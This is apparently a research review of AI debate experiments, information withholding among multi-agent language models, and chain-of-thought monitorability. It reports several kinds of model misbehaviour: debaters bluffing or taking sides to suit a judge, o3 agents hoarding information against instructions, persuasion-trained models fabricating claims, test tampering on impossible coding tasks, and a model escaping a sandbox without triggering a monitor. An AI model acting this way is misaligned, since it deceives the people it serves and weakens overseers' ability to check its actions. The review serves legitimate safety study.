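In debate, the judge hears a second opinion from someone with a stake in the verdict. If a critic with no such stake helped just as much, the improvement in Alice's answers would not be due to competition.

In one of Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions to the same problem without seeing any criticism of either. The solution it chose as better received a reward of 1, and the other received 0. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than one that assessed a single solution at a time, so competition alone did not make the solutions more honest. Debate helped because the rival could tell the judge about errors.

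The best evidence that a rival encourages disclosure comes from an older experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of each story the debaters quoted. For comparison, they trained the same model to persuade the judge without an opponent, a set-up called consultancy.

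After debate training, the model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. After consultancy training, the model quoted 70% fewer words, though the results varied so much that this drop was barely significant. It also repeated itself more, and the judge became no more accurate. The debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks specific to the trained judge.

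However, the debaters' replies to each other seemed to contribute little. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Most of the benefit during judging came from seeing both sides. During training, another speech may have made unsupported claims look weaker, which would explain why the debaters learned to quote more.

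In an earlier study by Khan and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debaters also had a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate beat consultancy, and its advantage grew as the debaters became more capable. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in that study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so part of debate's advantage may have come from a judge that was too easy to persuade. Both studies leave open whether debate helps when the judge can see everything but needs help with the reasoning.

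Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They did not train the models, and their critic was free to agree with the solution. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, a critic substantially improved the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further replies changed few verdicts.

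In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and it made the judge less careful. Without a critic, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and summarised the critic's argument instead of testing it. Adding an argument, even an honest one, can therefore reduce scrutiny. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same researchers, says more simply that debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

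The research group Arcadia Alignment tried to separate the value of having a critic from the value of making it better at winning. Training would have been expensive, so the researchers used best-of-N as a substitute. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every combination. They could then simulate a solver that picks the best of ten solutions, or a critic that picks the most damaging of ten critiques.

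Without a critic, picking programming solutions that the judge liked made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on these problems or on two other kinds of task. An extra rebuttal helped with programming and logic puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

This result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, which led them to conclude that Bob must train alongside Alice. The results may differ because the experiments optimised the solver to different degrees. Picking the best of ten attempts is much weaker optimisation than a long training run, which would give Alice time to find a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment also suggest that optimising the critic might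 start to matter under more optimisation pressure. Their main experiments used only 28 questions. They also did not test a neutral second opinion, because even their ordinary critic's prompt forbade it from conceding that a solution was correct.

### Persuasion, belief and the judge

A debater can write a good argument for a position it doesn't believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept 145 that each model answered consistently. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Each model then read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and chose a side to defend.

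The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had previously favoured. They did this with or without an opponent, so the cause was having a judge to persuade. Someone reading only the debate would not learn that the model had given the opposite answer when there was no one to persuade.

The models won more often when they argued for their own earlier answers, which supports the assumption that honest arguments have an advantage. But when another AI model compared pairs of arguments, it gave higher ratings to those that contradicted a model's earlier answer, particularly for clarity and relevance. A developer who rewarded clear writing might therefore reward models for defending positions they don't hold. Speaking second was also a significant advantage in these debates, and Bob always has that advantage over Alice's first solution. The experiment involved no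 training, and a consistent answer is only a rough measure of belief.

The same group later compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The researchers designed the experiment so that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing from a single consultant did not help them.

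The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Human judges had much more room to improve than AI judges, and after a debate they were still only moderately better than chance. Combining the votes of several people, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Neither voting nor discussion significantly improved the results of groups of AI judges. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

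### What the debaters were thinking

None of these studies reports how often a debater's private reasoning contradicted what it told the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe Bob's bluffs from the visible critiques, and their published transcripts contain only solutions, critiques and verdicts. Arcadia Alignment turned off private reasoning to save money, and its critics therefore had to look for errors while writing. They often announced a flaw, found that it wasn't one and moved on to another, which made the judge suspicious even when they eventually found a real error. The Qwen team came closest to looking for plans in debaters' reasoning. In preliminary tests that gave models feedback in their prompts instead of training them, the team noticed debaters reasoning about how to persuade the judge.

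Bob's private reasoning could show whether its false objections are deliberate. If Bob privately concludes that a solution is correct but tells the judge it contains a fatal flaw, it is knowingly withholding its verdict, and a developer reading the reasoning could catch it. If the false objection also appears in the private reasoning, the developer would find nothing suspicious. Bob may have made a mistake, or training may have changed how it reasons as well as what it writes. The misleading critique would look the same to the judge whether or not Bob's private reasoning contradicted it.

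## Do agents withhold information from each other because of the stakes?

Agents write to each other when they negotiate, divide up work or look for an answer together. An agent whose payoff conflicts with its listener's has a reason to leave things out. To tell whether this conflict explains what agents share, we need to compare what they share when their interests conflict, when their interests align, and when they have nothing to gain either way. It also matters whether an experiment trained the agents on a payoff or only described one in a prompt to an already trained model.

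### Agents that learned to communicate from scratch

Early experiments used small neural networks that could send each other initially meaningless symbols. Reinforcement learning determined whether the symbols came to mean anything. These agents had no habits from human text, so the payoffs mainly explain what they learned to tell each other.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained two agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items. The agents took turns making offers until one accepted, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. In some versions they could see each other's offers, which were binding. In others the offers were hidden, and the agents could exchange only nonbinding strings of symbols, a form of cheap talk.

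Each selfish agent's reward was the value of its own items, while in another group both agents received the total value of their items as a reward. To measure what the messages revealed, the researchers trained a classifier to guess each agent's private values from them. Without messages, the classifier was right 20% of the time.

| Symbols only | Selfish agents | Agents sharing a reward |
|---|---|---|
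| Correct guesses about the first agent's values | 21% | 26% |
| Correct guesses about the second agent's values | 25% | 81% |
| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 75% | 99% |

The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, although they could negotiate. They divided the items about evenly when they saw each other's binding offers. But an agent that stays silent isn't always withholding information because of the stakes. Even when the agents shared a reward, only the second one revealed its values, which the first used to work out a good division.

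*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a similar failure of cheap talk among selfish agents in other games. Such results suggested that only cooperative agents learn to communicate. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) tested this by varying how much the agents' interests conflicted. A sender sees its target on a circle and sends one symbol to a receiver, whose own target lies a fixed angle b further round. The receiver sees neither target and picks a point, and each agent's loss is the distance from that point to its own target. The agents' interests are identical at b = 0° and completely opposed at b = 180°.

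A random guess is on average 90° from each target, so the agents' total loss averages 180°. If the receiver picks a point between the two targets, the total loss equals b, the angle between them. With b = 60°, good communication can therefore reduce the total loss from 180° to 60°, and both agents can benefit. With b = 150°, it can reduce the total loss by only 30°.

The trained agents' messages became less informative as b increased, and conveyed almost nothing once b reached about 120°. This fits Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk and shows that agents can still share information when their interests are only partly opposed. The researchers searched for the best training settings at each value of b, so the results show what such agents can learn rather than what they usually learn.

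A message can also reveal more than the sender would want. When the sender transmitted a number instead of a symbol, the receiver often worked out its own target almost perfectly, even at 120° and 150°. The sender then did worse than if it had communicated nothing. This didn't happen in other versions with numerical messages, so it depended on the details of the set-up.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also repeated the negotiation over fruit and vegetables, though they could not reproduce the earlier results with free-form symbols. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything when neither could communicate. They then let each agent choose which parts of its offer to reveal. The second agent revealed its offers, but the first learned to hide everything, because visible offers led to a much more even split. When the researchers changed how the game ended so that both agents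 did badly without communication, both learned to communicate, so the payoffs do explain the withholding in this case.

The same is true of misleading messages in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A self-interested agent exchanged messages with a cooperative group that was trying to cover an area. The agent learned to send messages that harmed the group when it competed with them for the same area, but not when a barrier gave it a separate area, even though it could still message the group.

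A team may still communicate when a rival can overhear its messages, though the messages become less useful. In *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), predators learned to coordinate on a target even when their prey could listen. They caught prey less successfully than predators with a private channel, but much more successfully than predators that could not communicate.

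Language models are different because they have already learned from human text, which includes a lot of haggling and helping. Habits learned from that text also affect how the models act, so we can't assume that a payoff described in a prompt explains what they do.

### Failing to share without a rival

Groups of language models often fail to combine what they know, even when none of them gains by withholding it. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts a test from social psychology in which each member of a group holds a fact that the others lack. In one task, four agents play community leaders who must choose where villagers should go in a disaster. All four know nine facts, some of which point towards the wrong destination. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows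 that a dam upstream is about to release water. The bridge is ruled out only when these two facts are combined. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out a tunnel to East Town, which leaves the walk up North Hill as the correct choice.

Agents based on GPT-4.1 did three tasks of this kind. 1% of the agents chose correctly before discussion and 20% did after 15 rounds of it. When every agent had all the facts from the start, 43% chose correctly before discussion and 69% did afterwards.

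Dividing the facts among the agents lowered accuracy after discussion from 69% to 20%. The agents may have left facts out, or they may have mentioned them but failed to combine them. The researchers also did not tell the agents that their information differed, so each agent had little reason to think the others lacked its facts. Prompting the agents to be more cooperative did not solve the problem, because they then looked for agreement instead of information. Studies of competition need a baseline like this one to distinguish strategic withholding from ordinary failures of discussion.

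### Withholding when sharing costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues found that some models withheld information despite instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Their experiment ruled out the explanation that agents didn't know what others needed. Ten copies of a model played employees of a company for 20 rounds. Each agent started with its own set of the 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each worth $10,000 and requiring four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held each piece, and agents could send any number of messages for free. Agents kept a copy of any piece they sent.

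The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task once it is complete. Each task then takes about two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program following this policy averaged 204.

A model might fall short because it won't answer requests or because it is bad at making them. To tell these causes apart, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer. When the system answered every request truthfully, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The first three numeric columns below give completed tasks as a share of the program's 204. The last two show how much output changed from the ordinary version when the researchers added explicit instructions or a bonus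 for sharing.

| Model | Ordinary version | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
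| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |

OpenAI's o3 completed 95% of the possible tasks when the system answered its requests, so it could do the work. It completed only 15% when copies of it had to answer each other's requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It answered requests readily but was poor at making them.

The diagnosis of unwillingness is less secure for o3-mini. Automating its requests should only have helped, but its output fell from 50% to 17%. It had answered 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary version, so the automation seems to have changed its behaviour in some other way. Unwillingness doesn't fully explain o3's shortfall either, because with automated requests it submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces.

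The agents' own explanations support the diagnosis for o3. The prompt required each agent to write "private thoughts" about its strategy, which the other agents could not read. The researchers searched these thoughts for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's thoughts, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One copy of o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, and very little would be shared if all ten copies did the same.

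The prompt asked for these thoughts as part of the output, so they may be rationalisations of a choice rather than evidence of what caused it. Still, o3 hid information from the other agents while stating its intention where the researchers could read it.

Withholding information did not raise an agent's payoff directly, but it could have helped indirectly if other agents were willing to trade. An agent that cared only about its own tasks might therefore have had a reason to bargain, though doing so would still have violated the instruction to maximise the company's revenue.

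The explicit instructions told agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks as soon as they could. The bonus paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. With the bonus, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100, although it still answered only 69% of requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that instructions help models that lack competence and incentives help those that are unwilling to share. Their results only partly fit this, because GPT-5-mini was competent but unwilling, yet gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. The instructions told it to send information as well as how to do the job, so they could have addressed either problem. Both remedies were given in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained with such a bonus would keep sharing after the bonus ended.

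The experiment counts against the idea that agents withhold information only when their payoffs conflict, but it doesn't rule out perceived rivalry. The prompt included a board showing each agent's revenue, which a model may treat as a contest, and warned that agents could alter the information they sent. When the researchers hid the board and removed public system messages and the agents' memory of their own thoughts, output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 22% for o3 but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Any of these changes could be responsible.

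Output had almost no correlation with general capability across the eight models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, which is evidence against the explanation its title suggests. Models that reason at length before answering weren't consistently less willing to share either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is one of them, shared almost everything.

Reasoning models may behave differently when they gain from being selfish. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. Suppose four players have $10 each, and the organisers double the pot and divide it equally. Each dollar a player contributes returns 50 cents to that player and $1.50 to the other three combined. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by free-riding, or keeping its money while sharing in the pot. Yadav and colleagues cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita and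 colleagues, 2025), which found that reasoning models free-ride more in these games. Players gain by free-riding, so this finding can't explain why o3 withheld information when it had nothing to lose by sharing it. The finding is also only indirect evidence about disclosure, because free-riding involves keeping money rather than hiding reasons.

### Threatening agents with elimination

The Hunger Game Debate of Ma and colleagues made rivalry explicit through a zero-sum contest and the threat of removal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed each task over several rounds and could read all earlier proposals. None had been trained on the contest.

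Another model scored each message from 0 to 4 separately for exaggerated claims about the agent's own work, alarmist language, attacks on opponents and flattery. The average of these four scores is the over-competition score. The researchers also measured accuracy for search questions and factuality for research proposals and persuasive essays. For factuality, a model checked each claim against web search results and scored it 0 (false), 0.5 (partly true) or 1 (true).

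| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Contest and threat | Contest, threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

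The contest made the agents more boastful and less reliable, especially on tasks with no single right answer. The share of debates that drifted from their topic rose from 15% to 81% for essays but fell from 25% to 18% for research proposals.

Most of these outcomes have little to do with disclosure. Alarmist language, insults and flattery are matters of tone, and an agent can wander off topic without hiding anything. False claims and exaggeration are more relevant because they can obscure a proposal's weakness. But the study did not measure withholding. The researchers gave all the agents the same task and no private facts, so they could not check what an agent had left out.

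The fair judge commented on the proposals after every round, using criteria such as correctness, clarity and novelty. This reduced over-competition on every task and restored some of the lost factuality. But accuracy on the search questions fell to 0.10, half what it was without the judge. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

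The researchers also tried peer feedback, in which the agents voted on the worst proposal and the loser left the debate. On the essays, this lowered the average over-competition score to 0.70, about the same as with the fair judge, even though peer feedback carried out the threat of removal. But the votes became more strategic. Between the first and third rounds, scores for criticising a rival in order to survive rose from 0.08 to 0.42 out of 4, and scores for openly wanting to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80. An agent that votes to save itself but complains about the quality of a rival's essay obscures its real reason. A biased judge, which favoured one agent whatever it wrote, led to more flattery.

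After each debate, the researchers asked the agents to explain their conduct, once after telling them they had won and once after telling them they had lost. The announced outcome changed the explanations. When told it had won, o3 blamed the rules for its competitive behaviour 7% of the time, compared with 86% when told it had lost. Claude Opus 4 blamed the rules 42% of the time when told it had won and 2% when told it had lost. The agents' conduct was the same in both cases, so these explanations can't be a reliable account of its causes. But the researchers did not ask the same questions after an ordinary debate, so competition may not be what made the explanations unreliable.

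### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win rather than only prompting them. For each product, political candidate or news story, the model wrote two rival messages, each after a block of private thoughts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers, voters or social media users, who read both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning message and the thoughts that preceded it. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

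The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found false or misleading statements before and after training with the second method.

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen: before / after | Llama: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% / 1.3% | 2.3% / 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% / 7.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% / 4.8% | 7.8% / 5.5% |

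In one example, the original model wrote a sales pitch for a watch case without mentioning the material. After training, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone and the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

The study's best-known figure, a 189% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell by 29% on the same task. The number of misleading sales pitches changed very little. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about nine to 13. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. Still, disinformation in election messages rose by more than a quarter in both models. The persuasive gains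 also weren't limited to simulated audiences, since people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

These results concern false statements rather than withheld information, and they don't isolate the effect of rivalry. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on audience ratings of single messages. The models may therefore have learned to tell audiences what they liked, which a reward based on those single ratings could also teach. The audience saw two pitches but no replies, so a competing seller could not expose a lie such as the invented silicone.

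El and Zou checked the models' messages for deception but not the private reasoning behind them, so we can't tell whether the fabrications were deliberate.

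## Does ordinary reinforcement learning already make private reasoning less revealing?

To tell how competition affects private reasoning, we first need to know how ordinary reinforcement learning affects it when the model has no opponent. A chain of thought could become less revealing because the model needs less text to reach its answers, has more control over what it writes, or has an incentive to hide something. A rival could plausibly add to that incentive, but models may also write less or control their text better without ever competing.

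### What hint tests found

A hint test checks whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that influenced its answer. Researchers ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as the professor's preference for option C in the earlier example. If the model answers A without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought mentions using the hint.

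Models also change their answers at random, so the score needs a correction. Suppose each question has four options and, after seeing a hint, a model switches to the hinted option on 30% of questions and to one of the two remaining options on 6%. Random switches should land on each option about equally often, so they account for about 3% of questions where the model switches to the hinted option. The hint therefore caused about 27 of every 30 switches to that option, or 90%. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 36% of those 30 switches, the corrected score is 0.36 / 0.9, or 40%.

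Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some hints were innocent, such as the user's own opinion, while others gave the model an answer it wasn't authorized to see. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

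The Anthropic researchers also tracked faithfulness during reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. Faithfulness first rose by 63% and 41% relative to the starting point on the two sets of questions, then levelled off at scores of 28% and 20%. This training made the reasoning somewhat more revealing, but the model still left out most hints.

In another experiment, models were rewarded for following hints to wrong answers. They learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of six environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, even though the reward didn't penalise mentioning it. They probably had no need to write about the hint because copying an answer takes no working. The coding agent that Baker and colleagues trained had to work out how to cheat, and its reasoning usually revealed the cheating until they penalised such reasoning. Hint tests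 may therefore underestimate how much a chain of thought reveals about misbehaviour that takes several steps.

### A broader set of tests

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues published 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some are hint tests with an added monitor that reads attempts made with and without the hint. The researchers tell the monitor that the hint was present in both cases, so its instructions don't reveal the answer. Others use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solutions, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest concern a property of the outcome the researchers can establish independently. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible coding task must have tampered with them.

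Their score, described earlier, suits a study of reinforcement learning because training changes how often a model misbehaves, and the score doesn't depend on that rate. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating attempts and 99% of honest ones. If the model cheats half the time, 99% of the monitor's alarms are correct. If the model cheats 1% of the time, only half of the alarms are correct, although the reasoning is just as revealing. The score is about 0.98 in both cases.

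Most of the models were fairly easy to monitor, and reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and final answers. The one clear exception was that OpenAI's models scored very low on a test of whether reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user.

Longer reasoning generally raised the score when OpenAI varied how much effort the model put into thinking. Anthropic found that unfaithful reasoning was longer, but it compared faithful and unfaithful attempts by the same model. These findings could both be true, because a model might write at length when it is rationalising an answer and still reveal more when developers let it think harder.

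OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitorability rose early in two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI had several reasons to expect a decline, including that length limits encourage models to write less and that rewards for outputs can also affect the reasoning. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability. But the tests can detect at least crude damage, since they registered a drop when Guan and colleagues deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought.

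OpenAI also trained a family of models, varying the computing power used for pretraining (the initial stage of learning to predict text) a hundredfold. A smaller model that thought for longer could often match a larger one that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power needed to run the smaller model this way a "monitorability tax". Although OpenAI trained each size only once and one model was well off the trend, the results were an early sign that a more capable model might reveal less because it can do more of its reasoning before writing anything.

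### What changed in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran most of the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), at most chain lengths Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much smaller in longer chains. Astra also tended to write less, and sometimes wrote nothing, which left out evidence the monitor needed.

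It didn't close on a set of health questions that included the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of it, as in the hint tests. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A model's visible explanation can therefore become more open about an influence while its private reasoning becomes less open, so an experiment on competition would need to measure both.

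On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considered Astra's wording more ambiguous, but not necessarily deliberately so.

A monitor that read only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this improvement was real, as with the health answers, but in one test Astra scored better only because it was worse at concealing a violation. When the monitor could read everything, it still did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths.

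The decline extends beyond OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) summarises those tests and reports that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

One of the tests suggests that developers can't simply watch actions instead of reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI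 was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Reasoning that needs no text

OpenAI researchers attribute Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the chain of thought or a change in architecture. AISI's tests of Astra, which the system card also reports, support part of this explanation.

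| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning, in chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The times in the first row are estimates of how long a strong student would need for problems that the model solves half the time. In December, 凤凰网科技 reported an AISI estimate of about 40 minutes for Astra and no more than about six minutes for any earlier model. AISI warned in September that Astra's figure might be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data.

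A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps isn't necessarily hiding anything when it writes little, but its developers still lose evidence. If it takes a shortcut or acts on a bias in a step it no longer writes down, a monitor has no written record of it to check.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models for such unwritten reasoning by asking them to answer simple arithmetic and coding questions immediately. In some versions, they inserted the same sequence of irrelevant words or numbers, such as a list of animals, before the answer to every question. This text couldn't contain information about any particular answer, but it still improved the accuracy of many models, by up to 13 percentage points. With the extra text, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without becoming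 less accurate on its main task.

The extra text seems to give a model room for more computation, but this can't be the whole explanation. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B still improved when the researchers blocked information in the question from reaching the extra text. The text may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention. The effect depended heavily on the task, and Qwen3-235B didn't improve at all on multi-step arithmetic.

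Reinforcement learning did not strengthen this ability. It gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences about which irrelevant text to use, but no benefit that lasted into later tests. Baherwani and colleagues show that readable reasoning can omit computation that affects the answer, even without special training. They don't claim that models could use irrelevant text to escape detection in realistic settings.

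Later evidence also suggests that part of the decline comes from improving models before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predict text better, are better at reasoning without writing it out. It also reports that some architecture changes have the same effect.

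Astra's architecture became the subject of a public dispute. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes the same text through some of its layers several times so that it can do more computation before writing a token.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, responded that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He was relying on the news report, and was mostly worried that developers would extend the technique until models hardly needed written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This relieved several critics, but some doubted that OpenAI would keep the depth low if increasing it improved performance.

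*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, attributes much, but not all, of the decline to greater capability. Its author would have expected a model as capable as Astra to solve problems of about five to nine minutes without writing out its reasoning, well short of 30. That range is a personal estimate from a trend with few points, and contamination could account for some of the difference. The author also finds OpenAI's explanation, that capability alone caused the decline, more worrying than a training mistake, because a company could reverse that but each better model would be harder to monitor.

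### Control over the text

A model could also reveal less by choosing what to put in its chain of thought. Researchers test this ability by giving a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described more than 13,000 such tasks. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the 13 models it covers. The models generally understood the instruction and often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

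Larger models had somewhat more control over their chain of thought, but this control declined when models thought for longer and during reinforcement learning. In one small open model, Olmo-3-7B, compliance dropped more than tenfold during training on mathematics. At that point, ordinary reinforcement learning seemed to protect the chain of thought, perhaps because it favoured text that helped solve the problem over text that followed a user's instructions about style.

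Six months later, Astra complied 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, two models earlier. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control, so the increase isn't explained by Astra's shorter chains.

Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that Astra's control had increased during reinforcement learning, whereas previous models' control had not. He added that, across several generations of models, control was strongly correlated with the ability to reason without writing. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase control. It called its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. That forecast assumes developers do nothing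 to counter the trend, and Bakker and Anwar have already restored some monitorability with additional training.

The reversal is one of the main arguments in *Astra is hard to monitor*. If more reinforcement learning used to reduce control and now increases it, something other than the amount of training must have changed. The paper suggests that OpenAI might have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, as Anthropic did, or that newer training data contain many descriptions of how laboratories monitor models. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The March and September results also come from different models trained on different tasks, so they don't show which change in training mattered.

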